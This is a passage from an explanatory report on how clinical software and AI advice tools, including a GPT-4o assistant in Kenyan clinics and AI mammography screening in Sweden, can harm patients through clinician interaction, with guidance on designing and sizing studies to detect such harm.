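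Suppose doctors are wrong in 100 cases, and an AI that hasn't seen their opinions would be right in 80 of them. At these rates, the doctors would correct about 47 of their mistakes. If seeing those opinions reduced the AI's correct answers to 50, the doctors would correct only about 34. The estimate is rough, because cases that both get wrong are probably harder. The drop is a lost benefit rather than interaction harm. The patient with the torn aorta did suffer interaction harm, because the chatbot's agreement made his doctor skip the scan.

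Lopez and colleagues showed that a doctor's opinion can make a chatbot's answer worse, which is the first step in altered-answer harm. Whether the patient is harmed then depends on what the doctor does. The study did not measure how often this harm happens, because its doctors existed only as written notes, no clinician read the answers and no patient received treatment.

A simple precaution would be to send the case to the model in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the doctor's opinion, and to have the doctor write down a diagnosis before seeing the result. Neither could then copy the other's first answer. The doctor could still steer the model through her description of the case, for instance by leaving out the patient's back pain because it didn't fit the clot she suspected. Copying the findings from the patient's record would reduce that risk, though the record may contain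 an earlier doctor's guess.

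## Trials, usage records and incident reports from real patient care

Two large trials of AI tools in everyday care, one in Kenyan clinics and one in Swedish breast screening, found a benefit or no clear difference rather than harm. The most worrying results come from much simpler software. A kidney alert coincided with extra deaths at two hospitals, and a drug warning delayed urgent treatment for four patients. Both gave clinicians correct information, so testing the software alone would have found little wrong with either.

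### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, usually without symptoms, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. Many hospitals therefore use software that alerts staff to it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 2021).

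The alert used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. It appeared when the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times the patient's lowest level of the past week. Doctors define kidney injury by the same rule, so the alert was almost always correct. Laboratory errors triggered it for only 11 patients who did not have a kidney injury.

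For about half the patients, chosen at random, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It offered to add the injury to the patient's list of problems and linked to a menu of low-risk tests, but recommended no treatment. For the other patients, the software logged the alert without showing it.

Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. But the effect on deaths seemed to depend on the type of hospital.

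| Hospitals | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without the alert | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | |

About 27 more patients with the alert died at the non-teaching hospitals than expected from the death rate among patients without it, and about 28 fewer died at the teaching hospitals. Blaming the alert for the extra deaths therefore raises the question of whether it also saved lives at the teaching hospitals, though the difference there could easily be chance.

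The difference at the non-teaching hospitals is harder to dismiss. If the alert had no effect, a gap that large would arise only about three times in a thousand. The death rate among patients without the alert was 8.6%, the same as at these hospitals two years before the trial, so it wasn't unusually low. The relative risk of death with the alert was 1.82, and still 1.58 after allowing for how ill the patients were at the start.

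The finding could still be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but thought of dividing them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. With enough ways to group hospitals and outcomes, one may well produce a striking difference. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to blame the lack of teaching.

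The researchers also couldn't find a cause. Clinicians who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients, compared with 34.8% without it, and too much fluid can be dangerous. But differences in fluids didn't account for the deaths, and neither did differences in medication, visits from kidney specialists, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. The researchers suggest that the pop-up may have distracted staff from more urgent problems, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of blame. Teaching hospitals may have had more safeguards against the resulting mistakes. If any of these explanations is right, the deaths were interaction harm that began with a correct alert.

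An outside safety board reviewed the trial four times while it was running, but it looked only at combined results from the six hospitals, in which more deaths at some were offset by fewer at others. The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without consent because an alert seemed to carry minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues write that this assumption "proved incorrect", but their result is too uncertain to support that conclusion.

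The Yale group then tested a more specific alert on 5,060 patients with acute kidney injury at four hospitals. The alert named drugs the patient was taking that might affect the kidneys and linked to the page where the clinician could stop them. Clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it. The combined rate of death, dialysis and worsening injury was 23.1% with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

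This alert showed no sign of overall harm, although its effect again varied between hospitals. The result doesn't explain the earlier deaths, because the new alert gave clinicians different information and a specific action to consider.

### A drug warning that was hard to override

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania knew that clinicians often ignored ordinary warnings about drug combinations, so they built a stronger one. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, this "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

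The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new warning or to the hospitals' usual procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the new warning (57.2%) and 20 of 148 with the usual procedure (13.5%). The university's ethics board had at first rejected the study because the warning seemed so certain to work that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

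The same board stopped the trial after about six months. Two patients had waited too long for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The results appeared in 2010.

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four patients came to harm, but in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom says that introducing the warning "actually hurt people". He may have meant the delays, since all four patients needed the drug urgently.

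The drug combination was dangerous, as the warning stated, but the system couldn't identify patients for whom going without the drug was worse. Some patients with HIV, for example, may need both drugs, according to Penn Medicine. An ordinary warning lets the clinician make this judgement in seconds, but the stronger one delayed justified overrides as much as careless ones.

The four delays don't show whether the warning did more harm than good, because the trial's main measure was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders. At the rate seen under the usual procedure, they would have dropped about 26, so the warning stopped about 85 extra orders, or 21 for each delay. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the warning was worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of those extra orders would have led to a serious bleed.

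### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by Penda Health and OpenAI, reports on AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check a clinician's notes during the visit.

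The tool runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the tool flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the study started, so it compared 57 with the tool to 49 without it, over nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. For clinicians without it, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its responses but didn't display them.

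Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Judging by the published figures, treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits in the AI group and 57% of the others. A week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

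These ratings may overstate the improvement in care. The doctors judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, partly because it prompted them to add missing details. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

The effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. At first, clinicians left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, and those who could see the alerts did so only slightly less often than those who couldn't. The software was slow, and some alerts weren't reliably visible. Penda made the software faster, coached staff and gave each clinician feedback. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was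 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. GPT-4o was the underlying model throughout, so nobody could have predicted this change by testing the model alone.

Even when the tool's final response about treatment was a green tick, the raters found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits. A clinician who treated the tick as an all-clear might stop looking for such errors, which would be missed-error harm. Researchers could use the shadow-mode records to check for this. Among visits in which the tool's first response was green, they could compare the error rates of clinicians who saw the tick with those of clinicians who didn't.

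#### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

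After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw results point in the opposite direction, probably because patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the non-AI group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the 23% decrease and also that it wasn't statistically significant. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

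That makes a large average harm unlikely, but the trial was far too small to detect rare harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and independent reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes.

A panel of experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Partial adherence, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet identified in their proof as a possible source of harm, was the most common response.

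The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses were among the other 805. These responses didn't necessarily cause interaction harm, because following part of the advice may still be better than having none. To find harmful combinations, the experts would have to compare the final treatment with what the clinician had planned before the alert.

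Clinicians with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for clinicians without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. Alternatively, clinicians may have looked less carefully for risks that the tool hadn't mentioned. A review of the individual records could show which explanation is right.

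### Breast screening with and without AI

The best evidence that AI can help clinicians without causing serious harm on average comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

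*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. A radiologist could have spotted many of these, so interval cancers should become more common if the AI makes radiologists careless.

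| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that there was any reduction. It was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and it succeeded. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

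The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the rate of interval cancers stays the same. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the rate of interval cancers had been the same in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding those earlier may help. Others might never have made the woman ill.

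Some radiologists in the trial may still have missed cancers that the AI hadn't marked, as the readers in Yan Chen's experiment did. If so, the cancers that the AI helped to find probably offset most or all of those misses. The trial used one AI system in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so other programmes may get different results. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

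#### The record of older software

Earlier mammography software, known as computer-aided detection, had also looked promising in laboratory studies, where it marked a high proportion of cancers. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. The software cost more than $400 million a year and did not measurably improve accuracy.

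The result was worse for the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned, and the two sets often came from different clinics. These radiologists also read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would have included about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

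They also explain why software that marks most cancers may not help radiologists find more. On the most optimistic estimate, it would help them find one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, while also putting 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless areas. A radiologist would have to dismiss all of those and still take the one useful mark seriously. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to notice certain visible abnormalities if the software hadn't marked them.

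The American study doesn't contradict the Swedish trial, because they made different comparisons. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so Lehman's team compared single readers who used software with single readers who didn't. The Swedish trial compared one or two readers using AI with two readers working without it. Even the older software did better when the comparison was with two readers. The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it.

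The trial therefore can't show whether the Swedish result came from a better AI, from sending the riskiest mammograms to two people, or from both. A hospital that bought the same AI but had one radiologist read every mammogram should not expect the same result.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

A clinician who relies on a tool for months may become worse at working without it. Agweyu and colleagues warn of this, citing a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, AI can mark growths that might turn into cancer. The study found that when doctors did colonoscopies without AI, they detected such growths less often after their clinics had introduced AI than before.

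The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The patients might have changed, for example, or doctors might have been busier. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and then have all of them work without it.

Loss of skill also makes interaction harm harder to measure, because it lowers the baseline. In an invented example, a doctor without AI finds growths in 30 of every 100 patients. After a year with AI, the doctor finds them in 32 with the tool on and 25 with it off. A study that began at that point would measure a gain of seven patients per 100, although the gain since the AI was introduced is only two. Whenever the software broke down, the doctor would miss growths in five more patients per 100 than before the AI was introduced.

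In the first Penda study, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its responses. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them.

This is encouraging, but the measure came from the tool itself, so the result may partly reflect clinicians learning to write notes that the tool would accept. The study also lasted less than three months, and the clinicians never had to work without the tool after getting used to it.

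The timing of the software's advice may also explain the difference. AI Consult gives clinicians feedback after they have entered their own findings or decisions, so they keep practising those skills. Colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them, so the doctor may get less practice at searching. Testing both designs on the same task would show whether the timing matters.

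### Why incident reports rarely reveal the harm

Any Penda employee can file a patient safety report about a mistake, an injury or a near miss. During the first study, staff filed 12. Reviewers then checked whether AI Consult had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it.

| What the reviewers concluded | Clinicians without AI Consult | Clinicians with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produced a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm | 3 (warning hidden in shadow mode) | 3 (warning unseen or not followed) |
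| The tool failed to suggest a safer course | 0 | 3 |
| The record lacked necessary details, or the patient left early | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Each group included one death that the tool's warnings might have prevented. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the tool had produced several red alerts that the clinician wasn't shown. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

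The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. This is good evidence against the most obvious kind of harm, in which a clinician follows dangerous advice, but much weaker evidence against missed-error harm. In three cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course: a child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a woman in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug, and a clinician missed a positive test for a stomach infection. Korom and colleagues say the tool didn't change the course of these visits, but they can't know this without knowing what the clinicians would have done unaided. A clinician who expected the tool to catch unsuitable drugs might have checked less carefully.

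Reports also cover only a tiny share of errors. The doctors who rated visits in this study found a treatment error in about half of them, which would mean roughly 20,000 visits with an error across the whole study. Many of the errors were probably minor, such as missing advice to the patient, but 12 reports is still fewer than one per thousand of those visits.

Staff can report only harm they notice, and they will mention the software only if they suspect it played a part. The kidney trial shows how hard it would be to notice such harm and link it to the software. Its patients were already seriously ill, and 33 of the 386 who had no alert at the non-teaching hospitals died. If the alert caused some of the 59 deaths in the group that had it, staff could not have told them apart from deaths that would have happened anyway. The researchers could detect the possible harm only because they had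 a randomly chosen group for comparison.

The delays in the warfarin trial were easier to find because the software had blocked a specific order at a specific time, and the patient's record showed when the drug arrived. Harm is much harder to trace when a tool has only shifted a clinician's attention or made them more confident. A reviewer may then see correct advice and a clinician's mistake, and file the case as ordinary human error.

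### What clinicians say about the tools

Clinicians at Penda generally liked AI Consult. All 36 who answered an anonymous survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said it did so substantially. But 21 of the 57 clinicians with the tool didn't answer, and they may have been less enthusiastic. Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the tool's responses that they rated, but they rated only about one in eight.

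Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says it is rarely wrong.

Stories like this are good evidence that a tool helped in a particular case, because the clinician knows what she was about to do before the alert appeared. Harm is less likely to produce such a story. A clinician who overlooks something because the tool didn't mention it has no moment of surprise to remember, and may never learn what happened to the patient.

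The survey still contains useful warnings. One clinician wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead". Others complained of too many alerts, advice that kept changing during a visit, and recommendations that didn't fit Kenyan guidelines or the available drugs. The median visit in the first study lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

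Some complaints suggest a risk in how Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool. Managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. This probably helped clinicians take good advice more seriously, but it also gave them a reason not to overrule bad advice, much as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a doctor who fears blame. One clinician reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Leaving that alert red would have been right for the patient but would have counted against the clinician.

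## How to design a study that can detect these harms

Incident reports miss most interaction harm because nobody knows what the clinician would have done without the tool. A study can provide that comparison if the researchers plan for it. Suppose a tool recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with diabetes. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which usually does its damage slowly, but too much can lower it enough within hours to cause seizures or death.

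The doctor first writes a short note with a provisional plan. The tool then reads the note and the patient's record, and recommends a dose for the next 24 hours and times for nurses to check the patient's blood sugar. When the tool was tested on its own, it worked from stored records without notes, and specialists accepted 95% of its plans.

All three forms of interaction harm could still occur. The tool might recommend a higher dose with an extra check at 3 a.m., and the doctor might order the dose but not the check (sound-advice harm). The tool might overlook that a patient will stop eating before an operation, something the doctor used to check but now leaves to the tool (missed-error harm). Or the doctor's note might propose too high a dose, and the tool might agree, although it would have recommended less if it had seen only the record. The doctor, reassured, then doesn't call a specialist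 as they otherwise would have (altered-answer harm).

### Choosing the arms

The researchers begin with written cases, where a wrong dose can't hurt anyone. They run the tool on about 500 old records and ask three specialists to judge its plans. From these they choose 80 cases in which the plan was acceptable and 20 in which the tool made a mistake. Because the mistakes are the tool's own, they occur in the kinds of cases where it fails. Each doctor gets 16 randomly chosen cases with acceptable plans and 4 with mistakes. As in Joint Activity Testing, doctors see far more failures than they would at work.

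The study has four arms, three of which have 50 doctors each. All the doctors write a note and a provisional plan, and can then revise the plan.

| Arm | What happens | What researchers would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Doctors revise their plans without advice | Whether the tool made decisions worse, so all three harms |
| Tool alone | The tool runs on every case, with and without notes from the doctor-alone arm | Which bad decisions began with bad advice, and whether notes made the advice worse |
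| Team, record only | Doctors see advice that takes no account of their notes | Missed-error harm and sound-advice harm |
| Team, record and note | Doctors see advice that takes account of their notes | Whether altered answers lead to worse decisions |

The doctor-alone arm is easy to leave out. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and only about five measured how the AI changed accuracy compared with no advice. Doctors in this arm also get a chance to revise their plans, because people sometimes abandon a right answer on their own, and researchers might otherwise blame the tool for those changes.

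Without an arm that tests the tool alone, researchers could still find that doctors did worse with the tool than without it. But they wouldn't know whether to correct the model, change how it presents its advice or stop it from reading the clinical notes.

In 20 of the 22 studies, people made a decision before they saw the advice. This design suits the insulin tool, which works the same way in practice. It suits software that shows its advice immediately less well, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer may respond differently to the advice. A study of such software would need a group that sees the advice from the start.

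### Sorting the decisions

The researchers sort each decision by whether the doctor's provisional plan, the tool's plan and the final plan were each right. A plan is right only if the dose and the checks are safe together. Here are invented results for the 1,000 decisions in the record-only team arm.

| Doctor's provisional plan | Tool's plan | Final plan | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 588 |
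| Right | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 84 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 74 |

Doctors were right in 72.0% of cases before seeing the tool's advice and 79.8% after, and the tool was right in 80.0%. The tool helped on average, but 48 good plans became bad ones.

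Raees and Papangelis describe two common ways to measure reliance. The older one looks only at the advice and the final decision. When the tool was wrong, 110 of the 200 final plans were wrong, so "over-reliance" was 55%. But in 74 of those 110 cases, the doctor was already wrong. The newer approach counts only cases in which the advice could have changed the result:

- Doctors accepted wrong advice in 36 of the 120 cases where they had been right at first (30%).
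- Doctors rejected right advice in 80 of the 200 cases where they had been wrong at first (40%).

Rejecting right advice is a lost benefit, and accepting wrong advice is possible missed-error harm. Neither rate includes the 12 cases in which the doctor and the tool both had a safe plan but the final plan was unsafe. These cases are sound-advice harm, and the newer approach treats them as not applicable. Cabitza and colleagues include them in a third approach but call them "detrimental under-reliance". That name is misleading, because a doctor who ignored the tool completely would have kept a safe plan.

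These 12 cases matter more in practice than in the study, because the tool is wrong in 20% of the study's cases but only 5% of real ones. If doctors behaved the same way at work, then among 1,000 patients, about 14 safe plans would become unsafe after sound advice and 9 after wrong advice. The tool would also correct about 144 plans. Doctors would have changed some of the 14 on second thought anyway, and the doctor-alone arm can measure how often this happens. The 9 could be too low, because doctors might check less carefully once they had seen the tool make fewer mistakes.

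The study should mainly compare the final plans of doctors who have the tool with those of doctors who don't, and report the results separately for cases the tool got right and wrong. Provisional plans are a less reliable baseline because doctors who expect help may try less hard, as may have happened in the kidney-disease trial.

### Weighing errors by severity

Counting errors gives one that causes slightly high blood sugar the same weight as one that causes a seizure. A study can instead give mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24, as the NOHARM study did. The table applies these weights to the 144 errors that the tool would prevent among 1,000 real patients and the 23 it would add, using invented severities.

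| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented | 130 | 12 | 2 | 144 | 274 |
| Errors added | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 | 242 |

The tool prevents about six errors for each one it adds, but most of the errors it prevents are mild. The weighted benefit is small, and it would become a net harm if a severe error counted as 40 instead of 24. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the results, and report how the results change under other reasonable weights. They should score every final plan, even when the initial plan was already wrong, because advice can turn a slightly low dose into a dangerously high one.

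### Measuring the influence of advice

The usual measure of how far a doctor adjusts a dose towards the advice is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the doctor first plans 20 units of insulin and then settles on 26 after the tool recommends 32, the weight is (26 − 20) / (32 − 20) = 0.5, meaning the doctor moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect on the dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully.

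Whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on the advice. If 32 units was the right dose, the doctor made only half of the needed correction, but if it was dangerous, the doctor took on half of the error. The researchers should therefore report the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

Studies should also show how the weight clinicians give to advice varies. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked British general practitioners to estimate patients' cancer risk before and after seeing a risk calculator's estimate. On average, the doctors gave the calculator a weight of 0.54, moving about halfway towards its estimate, but they ignored it completely in 29% of their responses. Doctors' own accounts may not be a good guide to this variation. In an earlier interview study, experienced practitioners said they ignored the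 calculator when it contradicted them, but Pálfi and colleagues found that its influence didn't fall much when it disagreed with the doctor.

What doctors believe about the tool can also affect the result. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (2022), Bruun, White and colleagues gave 283 palliative care clinicians advice on whether patients would survive two weeks. All the advice came from the same algorithm. Clinicians gave it an average weight of 0.44 when they knew its source and 0.31 when they thought it came from another clinician. Gaube and colleagues found no such effect on diagnostic accuracy. To be safe, researchers should describe the insulin tool to participants as the hospital would describe it to staff.

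The formula is undefined when the doctor and the tool agree from the start, because the denominator is zero. Bruun and colleagues left such cases out. Doing the same in the insulin study would remove the cases in which agreement reassures a doctor who is wrong, which are the most important for altered-answer harm. In these cases, the researchers could record whether the doctor cancels a planned check or a call to a specialist.

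### What these measures miss in practice

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that studies of clinical AI depend too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They call this a "trap", after the initials, and give four reasons:

- Doctors often follow part of a recommendation or take an idea from it, so acceptance isn't a simple yes or no.
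- The AI may have a different role in the study than at work. Advice that seems useful in an experiment may be useless if the software shows it after the doctor has placed the order.
- The AI's task is only part of what the doctor is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a test or an early follow-up visit that helps the patient.
- The AI may be useful in ways nobody planned. Doctors might use its explanations to talk to patients or to justify a decision to colleagues.

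These objections are mainly about benefits that studies overlook, but the same gaps can hide harm. A doctor who spends five minutes questioning an insulin dose has five minutes less for the next patient, and no measure of reliance would include that lost time. The objection about wrong diagnoses is weaker, because Sivaraman and colleagues say that helpful follow-up could happen but don't measure how often it does. Until someone measures this, evidence that doctors adopt wrong advice is still a reason for concern.

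They want researchers to keep these measures but use them in more realistic studies. The insulin study could take place in a copy of the hospital's ordering software, where doctors can order tests, write instructions for nurses and call a specialist. The researchers would then judge the whole set of orders. Who takes part also matters. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, so these measures have mostly been used with people who knew little about the task.

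### How many doctors and cases

Suppose doctors alone are right in 60% of the cases that the tool gets wrong, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% when doctors use the tool. Each arm then needs about 170 decisions on cases that the tool gets wrong. That requires 3,400 decisions in total per arm if the tool is wrong in 5% of the study's cases, or 850 if it is wrong in 20%.

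This assumes that every decision is independent, but a careful doctor tends to be careful every time. If each doctor judges *m* of these cases and the correlation between one doctor's decisions is ρ, the number of decisions must be larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With four cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.15. Each arm then needs about 196 decisions on these cases, or 49 doctors, so the study has 50 per arm. With a correlation of 0.2, each arm would need 68 doctors.

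#### Showing that an event is rare

The company may instead want to show that doctors almost never accept an unsafe dose. If the true acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no acceptances in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, which is about 3/*n*. If doctors accept none of 300 unsafe recommendations, the researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If doctors accept one, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and showing a rate below 1% takes about 475 trials.

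A safe team could easily fail this test. If the true acceptance rate is 0.5%, doctors have only a 22% chance of accepting none of the 300 unsafe recommendations. Small studies can't provide this reassurance. The bedside simulation by Festor and colleagues included 76 unsafe recommendations, so the upper limit on the acceptance rate would have been nearly 4% even if physicians had stopped every one.

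Waiting for unsafe recommendations in ordinary care would take far too long. If one in every 200 of the tool's recommendations were unsafe, researchers would need about 60,000 recommendations to observe 300 unsafe ones.

Repeated cases from the same doctor can make the result look much stronger than it is. Suppose one doctor in 20 accepts every unsafe recommendation and the others accept none, so the true rate is 5%. If 30 doctors judge ten unsafe recommendations each, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 accepts any. The researchers would then see no acceptances in 300 decisions and wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1%. In this extreme case, the 300 decisions provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the correct upper limit is about 10%.

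Researchers need to test many doctors on many different mistakes. If 300 doctors all judge the same unsafe dose, the study shows how doctors respond to that dose but little about how they respond to others.

#### Comparing effects between groups

The researchers may also want to know whether the tool affects junior and senior doctors differently. This difference, which statisticians call an interaction, is harder to estimate than the average effect. With equal numbers of juniors and seniors, the estimate for each group uses only half the data, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is twice that of the average effect.

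The number of decisions needed also depends on the size of the difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains that a difference half as large as the average effect requires 16 times as much data. The table applies this reasoning to a tool that raises average accuracy from 70% to 80%. Detecting that average effect takes about 580 independent decisions.

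| Gain for juniors | Gain for seniors | Difference | Decisions needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | 580 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | 2,320 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | 9,280 |

*Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) likewise found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. When the interaction is half that size, the chance falls to about 10%. According to Gelman, estimates that reach statistical significance in that case are on average more than three times too large. This is another reason for caution about the extra deaths at non-teaching hospitals in the kidney alert trial.

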